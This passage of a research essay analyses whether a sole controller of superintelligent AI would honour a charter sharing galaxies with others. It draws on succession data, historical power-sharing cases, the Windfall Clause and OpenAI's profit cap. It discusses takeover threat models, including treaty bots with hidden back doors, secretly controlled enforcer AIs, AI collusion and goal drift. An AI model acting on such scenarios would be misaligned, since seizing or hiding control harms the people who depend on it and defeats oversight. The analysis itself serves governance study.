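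Even a general respect for property could leave the weak with very little. Assadi argues that conquerors have seldom taken everything. He also argues that the American government acted against its own interests when it drove the Cherokee from their land, because other tribes then had less reason to negotiate. But under an earlier plan, Native Americans would have sold most of their land under pressure and kept perhaps a tenth. Assadi thinks this plan was economically rational, though he doesn't call it just. He sees the near-extermination of the Tasmanians in the nineteenth century as the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational. The Tasmanians had far weaker technology than the colonists and did not share a system of property with them.

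Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI can do everything it needs alone. Such an AI would have no other investors to frighten, and so no practical reason to respect anyone's property. A sole controller would be in the same position. The incentive he describes might still help keep recipients from robbing one another, since each would have neighbours to fear.

### Between permission and independence

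If recipients can defend their shares against the controller, it is no longer a sole controller, because they can overrule its decisions about those resources. If they can't, they keep their shares only as long as the controller allows it, regardless of the charter's terms.

A position between these two is possible, because recipients can protect what they own without being able to take anything else. Suppose a galaxy is worth 10 units to the controller. If its owner can ensure that the controller would lose 11 units in seizing it, a controller that mainly wanted galaxies would leave it alone, even if that controller were far stronger than all the recipients together. A controller that wanted obedience might accept a much larger loss and seize the galaxy anyway.

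Recipients could discourage seizure by threatening to destroy what they own. Assadi suggested that weak AIs facing seizure might wreck the data centre they run on, leaving nothing to steal. Filan replied that as computers became more valuable, their owners would probably make them harder to break. A galaxy that nobody has settled would be even harder to ruin. The threat would also be useless against a controller that wanted to silence the owner. Anyone able to ruin a galaxy might also endanger the neighbours.

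Distance could protect some recipients, because an attack on another galaxy would take millions of years to arrive and the galaxy's owner could spend much of that time preparing. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry galaxies outside our own group out of reach, and their owners would then be safe from any new attack launched from here. But the controller would have to let settlers leave without its own AI aboard. If every probe carried an enforcer, as in Forethought's nightwatchman proposal, and the controller had secretly kept control of the enforcers, it would already have an army in each galaxy. Distance also helps only if defence takes fewer resources than attack, and nobody yet knows whether that is true of warfare between stars. It would not protect people who stay near the Earth.

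**Exit.** In Thompson's model, people can move some production to a rival's territory, but a sole controller has no rivals. It could create some by dividing its administration into several independent governments, somewhat like the federalism Weingast describes. Each government would need its own forces and income, and would have to want the people or resources that might move to it. People would need ships the controller couldn't stop and something valuable they could take with them, which is difficult if their share is a galaxy. The governments might also agree not to accept anyone who left. Thompson mentions collusion between AIs as one way people could become trapped.

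**Vetoes over shared systems.** The controller could give recipients joint control of something it needs, such as the factories that make its computer chips. 100 recipients might each hold a key, with the factories running only if at least 60 of them agree. Any 41 could then stop production in response to a seizure, much as a guild could stop trade. This works only if the controller can't replace the factories or run them without the keys. If it could build new ones in two years, it would only have to store two years' worth of chips before breaking the charter. Keyholders would also need a clear rule about when to refuse, or 41 of them could demand galaxies from everyone else in return for keeping the factories open.

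Instead of relying on a charter enforced by the controller's own AI, recipients could have AI guardians that answered to them. Assadi discusses similar systems called "treaty bots", which the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. He warns that these could contain hidden back doors and that some parties might be unable to inspect them. The AI enforcing a charter would pose the same risks. Recipients would need their own experts and hardware before they could trust a guardian, and enough weapons and energy for it to protect them.

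They would also have to decide whom the guardians obey. A single guardian strong enough to defeat the controller would take its place, and whoever commanded it would hold the power. If each recipient had a separate guardian, the controller could attack one at a time and offer the rest a share of the spoils, as the ruler did with the farmers and the townspeople. The guardians might coordinate better than people do, since they could watch constantly and commit in advance to defending one another. But if they could coordinate reliably, a majority could also unite to rob the minority.

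## Succession, factions and changing values

Recipients without guardians of their own depend on the controller still wanting what it wants today. That could change if a new person or generation takes over, one faction in the ruling group displaces another, or the same people come to want different things. We have plenty of historical evidence about new rulers and rival factions, but none about how one person's values change over thousands of years in power.

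### Who removes a ruler

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik examined how authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008. He excluded natural deaths, elections, votes by ruling bodies and hereditary successions, since leaders may have consented to those changes. That left 303 leaders whose removal he could clearly classify. Regime insiders, such as ministers and generals, removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

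Insiders are dangerous to a dictator because he needs them to run the country and command its troops. A single person whose AI systems obeyed nobody else would not need them, so these figures may have little relevance to such a controller. But a controller can also be a group, such as the leaders of a government or a company. Its members would be in much the same position as a dictator and his allies, with no outside authority to enforce agreements between them.

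Such a group could shrink to one person. Svolik describes leaders who begin as first among equals and gradually take more power until their allies can no longer threaten them. He thinks this should be rare, because the allies may resist at each step. If a leader had to win four contests with even odds in each, only one leader in 16 would succeed. Stalin succeeded, and if a council member did the same, outsiders whose shares came from the council's compromise could find themselves dealing with one person who had never liked that compromise.

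Formal rules can help the other members notice a leader's attempt to take more power early, but those members also need the strength to stop it. According to Svolik, China's rules on collective leadership restrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions, but not Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping, whose personal followings far exceeded anyone else's.

### Factions and other people's shares

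Disagreement inside the ruling group might protect outsiders. Suppose two factions hold 45 galaxies each and outsiders hold ten. A faction that seized the outsiders' galaxies would have 55 and might then dominate its rival, so each faction has a reason to stop the other from taking them, but also a reason to take them first. The outsiders are fairly safe if both factions can see a seizure coming and block it, but in great danger if a surprise attack would work. The factions could also agree to take five galaxies each and stay evenly matched.

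The risk to outsiders also depends on how many factions must agree to revoke their shares. Suppose there are three factions, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wanting to revoke the shares in a given decade. If any faction can do this alone, the risk is about 27 percent per decade. It falls to about 3 percent if two must agree and to 0.1 percent if all three must. But real factions would bargain, and one that had no wish to hurt the outsiders might still agree to revoke their shares in return for something it wanted more.

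A leader who needs other members' support can also reward them with outsiders' galaxies and keep the leader's own. Svolik notes that once a regime depends on soldiers, they often demand more than they need for their work, and that Egypt's military runs a large group of businesses. A losing faction might instead offer outsiders more galaxies in return for help, but only if the outsiders had help to give.

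### The problem of naming an heir

Even a ruler with loyal allies eventually dies. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes how the deaths of European monarchs between 1000 and 1800 set off civil and international wars, with the insecurity ending only when a new monarch had secured the throne. If a ruler names no heir, supporters cannot tell who will reward their loyalty later, and they may start preparing for a fight. Naming an heir gives that person a motive to hasten the succession, which political scientists call the crown-prince problem.

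An heir's age can determine whether he does better to wait or to attempt a coup. Suppose a king is 45 and everyone expects to live to 65. A coup has a 40 percent chance of success, and the plotter dies if it fails. The king's 25-year-old son can expect 20 years on the throne if he waits. A coup would give him a 40 percent chance of 40 years, or 16 on average, so he does better to wait. The king's 43-year-old brother would get only two years by waiting, compared with an average of 8.8 from a coup.

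This is an argument for primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested it in *Delivering Stability*, using data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted monarchs as deposed if domestic opponents murdered them or forced them to abdicate, or if they died in a civil war.

| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
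|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son inherits | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Eldest brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Strong kings may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture, so Kokkonen and Sundell also compared different periods within the same states, 12 of which had changed their succession rule. The risk of deposition was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. They also found that kings succeeded by a brother were about four times as likely to have lost the throne as kings succeeded by a son. This is weaker evidence, because people who overthrow a king have good reason not to crown his son. A later book on 27 monarchies, summarised in Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, also links primogeniture to fewer civil wars when the throne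 changed hands.

These findings concern the safety of rulers, but a peaceful succession helps recipients only if the heir wants to keep the charter. A controller that left everything to its eldest child to avoid a fight could not choose the child most committed to the charter. Kokkonen and Sundell suggest that European states faced a similar tradeoff, since primogeniture sometimes produced inept monarchs and at first seems to have left states more exposed to foreign enemies.

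A controller could choose an heir for their views and keep the power to replace them. In the model in *Successor's Dilemma* (Li, Yu and Zhang, 2015), rulers appoint successors only when they can remove them. But an heir who could be replaced for disagreeing would have a strong reason to praise the charter until they inherited, whether or not they believed in it.

### How long a charter could last

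A charter may not last even if each successor is very likely to uphold it. If each of 50 successors upholds the charter with 95 percent probability, it has only an 8 percent chance of surviving them all. At the average reign lengths in the table, 50 rulers would cover about 1,080 years under primogeniture but only 455 under inheritance by brothers. For the charter to have a 90 percent chance of surviving all 50, each successor would have to uphold it with a probability of about 99.8 percent.

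Yearly risks add up in the same way. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, the charter has an even chance of lasting 693 years and about a 0.005 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. A 90 percent chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk of about one in ten million.

However, the risk may fall as institutions settle and people get used to the arrangement. If it starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every century, the charter has about an 87 percent chance of never ending. The risk could also fall more slowly, in inverse proportion to the charter's age. If it is 0.1 percent a year at 100 years and 0.01 percent at 1,000 years, a charter that survives its first century has about a 40 percent chance of reaching a million years, but it will almost certainly fail eventually.

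The average risk can also fall without any controller becoming more trustworthy. Suppose half of all possible controllers have a 1 percent yearly chance of revoking the charter and the other half have a 0.01 percent chance. After 500 years, nearly all the surviving charters would belong to the more reliable controllers, and the average yearly risk among them would have fallen from about 0.5 percent to under 0.02 percent. At the start, recipients who did not know which kind of controller they had should give their charter about an 18 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. If they assumed a constant risk of 0.5 percent, they would put the chance at practically zero.

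### Rulers who do not age

Rulers might avoid succession by not ageing. Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Longer lives and better methods of keeping power are possible explanations.

The economist Bryan Caplan and the researcher Anders Sandberg disagree about how much longer dictators would rule if they did not age. Caplan put the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80 percent. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Sandberg used data on past political leaders to estimate that authoritarian rulers who did not age would stay in power only about four years longer, on top of an average of roughly 12. Authoritarian rulers’ risk of losing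 power is high at first, falls as they get rid of competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of age. Most lose power to the people around them long before old age matters.

That average is a poor guide to the few rulers whom nobody around them can remove. Stalin lost power to a stroke, and Fidel Castro retired after half a century. A controller would probably be more like them than like the typical dictator. If it did not age and had a 0.1 percent risk of losing power each year, its expected reign would be about 1,000 years. The early fall in risk should not reassure recipients either, because the competitors a ruler removes could include anyone with enough independent power to defend a share.

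Ending ageing would also make the crown-prince problem worse. The 25-year-old son waits because he expects to outlive his father. If the father never ages, the son may gain nothing by waiting. The ruler would probably be safest naming nobody, but then supporters would have no agreed successor if an accident killed the ruler.

Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. But each copy might want to be in charge, and would know that the others wanted the same. Copies of someone who cared about a cause rather than about ruling personally would have less to fight over. Forethought also expects rulers to be able to design the preferences of later generations so that they support the existing arrangement.

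According to Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), the great danger is that technology could solve the succession problem and so make totalitarian rule last. Totalitarian states that compete with freer ones fall behind unless they let their future leaders see life abroad, and what these leaders see weakens their commitment to totalitarian rule. A sole controller would have no freer rivals, so it could keep its heirs at home. Technology that solves the succession problem could also make a generous charter last longer.

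Succession sometimes helps people under a harsh regime. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* discusses the argument that communism collapsed because the rulers after Stalin, especially Gorbachev, lost their nerve. If a controller shared only grudgingly at the start, its permanent rule would deny recipients the chance of a kinder successor.

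Handing the charter to AI systems could remove the need for successors, but the systems' interpretation of their goal could still drift even if its wording never changed. Suppose the charter guarantees a galaxy to each living recipient, and after 5,000 years some recipients have merged their minds while others exist only as copies. The AI systems would have to decide which of them still counted as recipients. If the systems accepted a plausible but mistaken argument, they could leave many with nothing while still aiming to do what the founders wanted.

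### Whether time improves a ruler

Herd expects security and honest advice to make a ruler kinder, and very long lives may strengthen his case. Most people want company, and courtiers who agree with everything are unsatisfying companions. After a few thousand years, a ruler might want friends who could surprise it, which would require them to have some independence. Knowing people better also tends to make it easier to sympathize with them, and old hatreds may fade once there is nothing left to fight over.

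But closeness does not always produce affection, as bitter divorces after long marriages show. A ruler could also choose its company to avoid meeting anyone whose share was in danger. Bigots who talk only to one another have little reason to reconsider, and a ruler could find flattering AI companions amusing enough that it never looked for anyone else. Forethought adds that moral progress may depend partly on new generations replacing old ones, much as the physicist Max Planck suggested of science, and an unageing ruler would block that route to progress.

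Neither view has been tested, because nobody has lived long enough. Isolation seems the greater danger, because a ruler could make its prejudices permanent before outgrowing them. Forethought gives the example of a religious zealot who alters his own mind so that no evidence can weaken his faith.

A ruler whose values improved might also be more likely to break the charter. Suppose that, after centuries of honest reflection, it concluded that it should relieve as much suffering as possible. It might then take back galaxies from people who were using them for art. Many observers might think the ruler better than it was when it made the promise, but the artists would still lose their shares.

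Drift can also make a controller more generous. It might first give people a moon each to stop them complaining, then grow fond of what they built and give them galaxies. Suppose its goodwill rises or falls by one step each century, with equal probability, and starts ten steps above the level at which it would permanently revoke the charter. The charter then has about a 68 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years and an 8 percent chance of lasting a million. But if it lasts a million years, the controller's goodwill will on average be about 125 steps above that level, and people may own far more than they were first promised.

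A charter with an independent enforcer could let the controller add to people's shares but never reduce them. Recipients would then gain whenever the controller became more generous and lose nothing when it became less so. The additions would have to come from the controller's own holdings. Otherwise, it could dilute its critics' shares by giving more to its friends.

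## Dominant powers that shared or gave up advantage

Nobody has yet had a controller's power, but some rulers and governments have been much stronger than anyone who could object to their decisions, and a few of them gave up some of that power. A case is a useful precedent only if the power dominated the people it shared with, could have kept its advantage, and gave up control as well as income. A king who doubles everyone's pension but still appoints every minister doesn't qualify, because his subjects have gained no say in how they are governed.

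Famous examples can mislead, since people remember them partly because they are unusual. If 1,000 dominant rulers could have shared power and ten did, a book about generous rulers would describe those ten, and its readers might think sharing was fairly normal. A study that tried to include every case of one kind is a safer place to start.

### How often rulers meant to share

In *Democracy by mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined moves from authoritarian rule towards democracy between 1800 and 2015. Scholars disagree about what counts as such a move, so he used eight definitions, which together produced 316 episodes. He dropped 46, mostly because he could find no democratic reform at the time. For the other 270, he used more than 2,000 sources, including histories, memoirs, diaries and news reports, to judge whether the rulers had chosen to share power or had lost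 it through a mistake. He counted a choice as a mistake if another feasible choice would have given the ruler a better expected result. By this definition, rulers who lost a sensible gamble or gave up power to avoid bloodshed did not make a mistake.

On average across the eight definitions, rulers chose democracy deliberately in 23 percent of cases. In another 3 percent, they lost power without making a clear mistake. In the remaining 74 percent, at least one mistake by the rulers probably helped bring about democracy.

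Many of these mistakes came from overconfidence. In 1848 Adolphe Thiers begged King Louis-Philippe of France to extend the vote from about 0.5 percent of the population to 0.8 percent. Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman's account for general readers, suggests this would probably have calmed the unrest. The king refused, and soon fled to England. General Pinochet of Chile called a plebiscite that he was certain of winning, and lost. Franco chose Juan Carlos to preserve the Spanish dictatorship after his death, but Juan Carlos and his prime minister dismantled it. Between 7 and 12 percent of the transitions involved a mistake like Franco's, in which the regime trusted someone who turned out to want democracy or to be unable to resist it. A controller that never aged and named no heir would avoid most mistakes of this kind.

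Even the deliberate cases rarely pass the test. Treisman checked five theories about why rulers might share power on purpose. The most successful theory fit 16 percent of all cases. It describes a compromise between groups that have fought to a stalemate, so neither is dominant. The theory that elites share power to prevent a revolution, by making their promise of redistribution believable, fit only about 5 percent. In roughly two-thirds of the deliberate cases, none of the five theories applied, and the rulers had other reasons, such as foreign occupation or international pressure.

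One scholar made nearly all of these judgements, and each required a guess about what would have happened if the ruler had acted differently. Still, a research assistant who classified 14 randomly chosen cases without seeing his results mostly agreed with him. About two-thirds of the rulers who made one mistake also made a second, so the overall finding could hold even if quite a few of the judgements were wrong. A more serious limit is that the study covers only episodes that ended in freer government and leaves out every ruler who kept all their power, so 23 percent is not the chance that a dominant ruler will share power.

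If Treisman is right, most rulers who ended up sharing power had been trying to keep it. A controller with a superintelligent adviser would probably make fewer mistakes, and its mistakes would matter less. Louis-Philippe's refusal led to his overthrow because his troops failed to stop the crowds in Paris. A controller with an army of loyal robots could completely misjudge its popularity and still keep power.

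### Bhutan's kings

Treisman's *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* (2020) includes Bhutan in 2008 among the episodes, and this small kingdom comes closest to passing the test. The reforms took more than 50 years. In *Causes and Conditions of Bhutan's Democratic Transition*, Penjore, a researcher in the capital who admires the monarchy, describes how the third king set up a National Assembly in 1953. He later gave up his veto over its decisions and let it hold a vote of no confidence in him. That vote must have lapsed, because his son, the fourth king, restored it in 1998. The fourth king also handed executive power to ministers elected by the assembly that year, and in 2001 he ordered the drafting of a written constitution. He abdicated in favour of his son in 2006, and Bhutan elected a parliament two years later.

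*Democratization by decree* (Turner, Chuki and Tshering, 2011) concludes that Bhutan's monarchy democratized without pressure from either the elite or the public. According to Sinpeng's *Democracy from Above*, the public resisted reforms that took power away from the king. The middle class was small, and the state earned much of its revenue by selling hydroelectricity instead of taxing people. The king therefore depended less on his subjects' work than most rulers have, which makes him a better stand-in for a controller whose machines do the work.

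Penjore reports that the fourth king favoured democracy because a monarchy chooses its ruler by birth rather than merit, and because a country's safety should not depend on one person. The king also thought the best time to introduce democracy was when people trusted one another and the country was peaceful and growing. But Penjore names protecting Bhutan's independence as another motive. India had absorbed the neighbouring kingdom of Sikkim in 1975, and the king may have thought that a country with an elected government would be harder to absorb. So he may have had a strategic reason to act, although nobody forced him to.

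Very little inside the country would stop a later king from taking the power back. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report* (2026) describes a small political elite that is loyal to the king, an army that has never challenged the state, and no domestic group able to veto the government. The king must formally accept a bill if both houses of parliament insist on it, but they are very unlikely to oppose him. India has far more leverage because it accounts for over 80 percent of Bhutan's foreign trade, but it seems to use that leverage mainly for its own purposes. In 2013, soon after Bhutan's prime minister talked with China's, India withdrew its subsidies on the cooking gas and kerosene it sold to Bhutan.

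So far the kings have kept their word. Bhutan has held four general elections, and voters removed the governing party in each of the last three. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) rates the country as free, scoring it 69 out of 100. But eighteen years is a short time. An arrangement with a 5 percent chance of ending each year would have about a 40 percent chance of lasting that long.

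The fourth king's government had also narrowed the group that would share power. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, thousands of Lhotshampas, or ethnic Nepalis, fled Bhutan or were expelled. A strict 1985 citizenship law had already made it hard for many people to prove they were citizens. Some Nepali-speaking political prisoners from that period are still in jail, according to Freedom House. When the United States deported dozens of refugees to Bhutan in 2025, the authorities there tried to move them quickly to Nepal. A controller could likewise exclude some people before sharing generously with everyone else.

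### The United States and its allies

At the end of the Second World War, the United States produced roughly half of the world's industrial goods, and until 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs. It gave up income by spending about $13 billion on rebuilding western Europe under the Marshall Plan, and it gave up some control by helping to create institutions that limited its own actions. NATO makes decisions by consensus, so even its smallest member can block one, and the trade rules agreed in 1947 applied to the United States as well as to the other signatories. The United States also kept considerable control through its veto in the United Nations Security Council, the largest share of votes in the International Monetary Fund and command of NATO's forces in Europe.

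In 2001 the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued that a country that has just won a great war has good reason to restrain itself, because its advantage will probably shrink and weaker states will accept its leadership more readily if institutions protect them from domination. Suppose a leading state can take 70 of every 100 units by force today but expects to be able to take only 30 a generation later, and each use of force consumes 10 units. Force would bring it 60 now and 20 later, for a total of 80. Rules that gave it 50 each time would bring it a total of 100.

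The argument depends on the state expecting to decline. If it could keep taking 70, force would bring it 120 in total and it would have no reason to offer the rules. A controller that expected to stay in control would be in the same position.

Graham Allison, another political scientist, argued in 2018 that rivalry with the Soviet Union explains most of what the United States did, and that there would have been no Marshall Plan or NATO without the Soviet threat. The timing partly supports him. Both came after relations with Moscow had broken down, but the United States had helped plan the monetary institutions and the United Nations while it was still allied with the Soviet Union.

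Events after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 give each of them some support. NATO survived and took in new members, which is hard to explain if a common enemy was all that held it together. But the United States also became more willing to act without permission. It invaded Iraq in 2003 without clear authority from the Security Council. Later, while remaining a member of the World Trade Organization, it blocked the appointment of judges to the organisation's appeal court, which could give final rulings against it. By December 2019, the court had too few judges to hear new cases.

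The allies were always in a much stronger position than a controller's recipients would be. They had their own armies, territory and governments, and the United States needed their bases and soldiers. Even in 1945, the United States had only a few atomic bombs and a public that wanted its soldiers home, so it could not simply have governed Europe and Asia by force for decades.

### The Edict of Nantes

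Henry IV of France, a Protestant who had converted to Catholicism, issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598, after more than 30 years of civil wars between Catholics and Protestants. It gave France's roughly one million Protestants freedom of conscience, the right to worship in certain places, access to public office, and special courts with judges from both religions. Separate royal warrants let them hold about 150 strongholds, and the crown paid for many of the garrisons.

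Henry fails the first part of the test. The Protestants had soldiers and fortified towns, he had not yet made peace with Spain, and he might have lost the throne in another civil war. The strongholds also let the Protestants enforce the bargain, which protected them unusually well, but later kings saw a state within the state. Some Protestants rebelled in the 1620s, and Louis XIII's army starved their main port, La Rochelle, into surrender in 1628. The following year he took away their remaining strongholds and political assemblies but left them their religious rights.

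From then on the Protestants depended on the crown's goodwill. They stayed largely loyal when nobles and judges rebelled during Louis XIV's childhood, and in 1652 the government thanked them by confirming the edict. But once Louis ruled in person, officials began to read the edict as narrowly as they could, closing churches and shutting Protestants out of one profession after another. From 1681 they lodged soldiers in Protestant homes and let the soldiers treat each family as badly as they liked until it converted.

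In 1685 Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which Henry IV had called perpetual and irrevocable. Louis said the edict no longer served any purpose because most Protestants had become Catholics, but his officials had used force to produce those conversions. Around 200,000 Protestants, many of them skilled workers, left France even though the king had forbidden them to go.

The edict lasted 87 years, 56 of them after the Protestants had lost their strongholds, so their rights outlasted their ability to defend them. A Protestant living midway through those 56 years could reasonably have thought the arrangement was safe.

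### Hong Kong

In 1984 Britain agreed to return Hong Kong to China in 1997, when its lease on most of the territory would run out. In their treaty, the Joint Declaration, China promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy in everything except defence and foreign affairs. The territory would keep its own courts, currency, economic system and civil liberties for 50 years.

China was plainly dominant, since it could have taken Hong Kong by force, but it had good reasons to promise restraint. Hong Kong's economy was nearly a fifth the size of the mainland's in 1997, foreign investors used it as their way into China, and Beijing hoped a successful example would attract Taiwan. By 2020 Hong Kong's economy was less than 3 percent the size of the mainland's, and most people in Taiwan had long since rejected the model.

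Beijing also kept most of the power to change the promise. The central government formally appoints Hong Kong's chief executive, and a committee of China's parliament has the final say on what the territory's constitution means. Britain could complain, but the treaty provided no court to hear disputes and no penalty for a breach. Hong Kong's people had no army, but they could protest. In 2003, a march of about half a million people persuaded the local government to withdraw a security bill.

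After much larger protests in 2019, Beijing stopped relying on the local government. On June 30, 2020, the same committee imposed a national security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with sentences of up to life in prison. The following year Beijing cut the number of directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and created a committee to vet every candidate.

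Britain and China disagree about whether this broke the promise. Britain called the security law a clear and serious breach of the Joint Declaration, and in 2021 it declared China to be in ongoing non-compliance. China replies that every central government is responsible for national security, that the law restored order, and that Hong Kong still has its own economic and legal systems. It also says that the treaty gives Britain no right to supervise Hong Kong after 1997. Britain's case seems much stronger on civil liberties and elections than on money and trade, where most of the promised system remains. But no authority above Beijing can settle the question, so China in effect decides for itself whether it has kept its promise.

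### What the cases have in common

The Protestants appear twice in the table because their position changed so much in 1629.

| Case | External rival | Need for recipients' cooperation | Recipients' independent power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutan from 2008 | None forcing reform, but two powerful neighbours | Low | Very little | Still in place after 18 years |
| United States and allies from 1945 | Soviet Union until 1991 | High | Substantial | NATO survives, but Washington has weakened some rules |
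| French Protestants, 1598–1629 | Spain | High at first | Strongholds and soldiers | Religious rights kept, strongholds lost in war |
| French Protestants, 1629–1685 | Several | Lower | Almost none | Revoked after 56 years |
| Hong Kong from 1997 | Growing rivalry with the United States | High at first, then much lower | Protest only | Security law after 23 years |

In France and Hong Kong, the stronger side stopped keeping important promises after it came to need the other side less. Bhutan is the exception, since its kings had little need to share power at the start and have kept sharing it anyway. Five cases can't establish a rule, especially since they were chosen partly for their fame, but they suggest that how a promise begins may be little help in predicting how it will end.

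### How far the record carries over

Past rulers needed their subjects and feared being overthrown. Needing them mostly encouraged rulers to share, as when medieval rulers gave privileges to merchant guilds whose trade they wanted. Fear could persuade a ruler to make concessions before a revolt, but it could also make giving up power seem too dangerous, because people with old grievances might use their new freedom to take revenge. A controller would have neither motive, so it would lack the usual reasons to share as well as one of the best reasons not to, which is the fear of revenge.

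In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd concludes that past leaders offer "only tangential evidence" about a ruler with superintelligent AI. He blames past abuses on fear, greed and bad advice, and argues that a ruler without these would act purely on their own preferences. He is right that it is therefore unsafe to predict how cruel a controller would be from how cruel the average tyrant was.

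However, the same differences weaken the hopeful evidence. Most of Treisman's transitions happened because rulers made mistakes that others could exploit, and the American case depended on a rival, useful allies and perhaps an expected decline. If a controller is too well informed and too secure for any of this to apply, it would have to share for other reasons, and history offers very few examples of that.

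Those few examples are still some evidence about preferences. Louis XIV was more secure at home than most kings of his century. The Protestants had been loyal, and persecuting them drove away taxpayers and skilled workers, so neither greed nor fear of revolt explains the revocation very well. He wanted a country with one religion. Herd could answer that officials misled Louis about how many people had sincerely converted, and that an honest AI would have told him the truth. But a king who wanted everyone to be Catholic might have responded to the truth with harsher measures.

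The fourth king of Bhutan is better evidence for Herd, because he gave up power when he was popular and his country was at peace, and said this was the right time. Security may have made him generous. Yet he had been on the throne for more than a decade when his government drove out the Lhotshampas, and the reforms that followed did not bring them back. Neither case proves much about what most people would do with total power, but together they make it hard to believe that security alone would lead a ruler to share with everyone.

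A controller would start with roughly the power the French crown had in 1685, when it could revoke the Edict of Nantes without fearing Huguenot armies. Companies that now promise to share the wealth from AI are closer to Henry IV when he issued the edict in 1598, because they still need employees, customers and governments.

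## Proposals and promises to share the wealth from AI

AI companies can still make believable promises, because a court can hold them to a contract. If a company became too powerful for the courts to control, the value of its promise would depend on what the promise gives people, who can change its terms and who can enforce them.

### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI firms sign a binding contract to give away part of any extreme profits. The share owed rises with a firm's profits relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In their illustrative version, a firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of it, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent of it, and 50 percent on anything above that. Apple, the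 most profitable technology company of 2018, made profits of about 0.06 percent of gross world product that year and would have owed nothing.

Suppose a firm makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, or a tenth of its profits, which is $49 each for ten billion people. Even a firm whose profits equalled world product would owe only 47 percent of them.

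O'Keefe and colleagues think firms might sign out of self-interest. Customers might think better of the firm, researchers might accept lower pay to work there, and governments might be less inclined to seize its profits. These benefits start immediately, and the firm will probably never owe the large payments. If a firm had a 1 percent chance of making that $5 trillion every year from 2060, the promise would cost it about $650 million in present value, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

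The promise has a low expected cost only while the firm doubts that it will win. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a firm with a clear prospect of windfall profits will be less willing to sign. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Mueller and Harack modelled firms racing to build transformative AI and found that joining benefits a firm in a wide range of scenarios. Firms in the model rarely want to withdraw, even after they learn how capable their rivals are. But these firms are still competing, and a firm that has already won has less to gain from its reputation.

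The firm would sign the contract with a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and spends it for humanity's benefit. If the firm didn't pay, the distributor would sue. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the firm would by then be one of the most powerful agents in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* examines what a court could order after a breach, such as damages or performance of the contract. These safeguards and remedies would work only if the firm obeyed the court.

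The clause also leaves control of the AI with the firm. Its designers considered paying the distributor in shares, but recommended shares without votes.

One historical precedent shows how little say the intended recipients of shared wealth may have. A company in the Belgian Congo made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in the colony. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits, and the Congolese had no way to accept the money themselves.

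### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital. OpenAI (2019) announced that its first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and that any returns beyond that would belong to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. It added that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

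Outsiders never knew exactly how much OpenAI had promised under its profit cap. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The paper also cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would pass 600 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A separate nonprofit would pay for work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain criticized the plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), saying that the nonprofit would have lost control of the company and that press reports put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion.

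Two state attorneys general had the power to challenge this plan. California's, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries in this case as "all of humanity". In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was meeting all its legal obligations. But that month, after pressure from both officials, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

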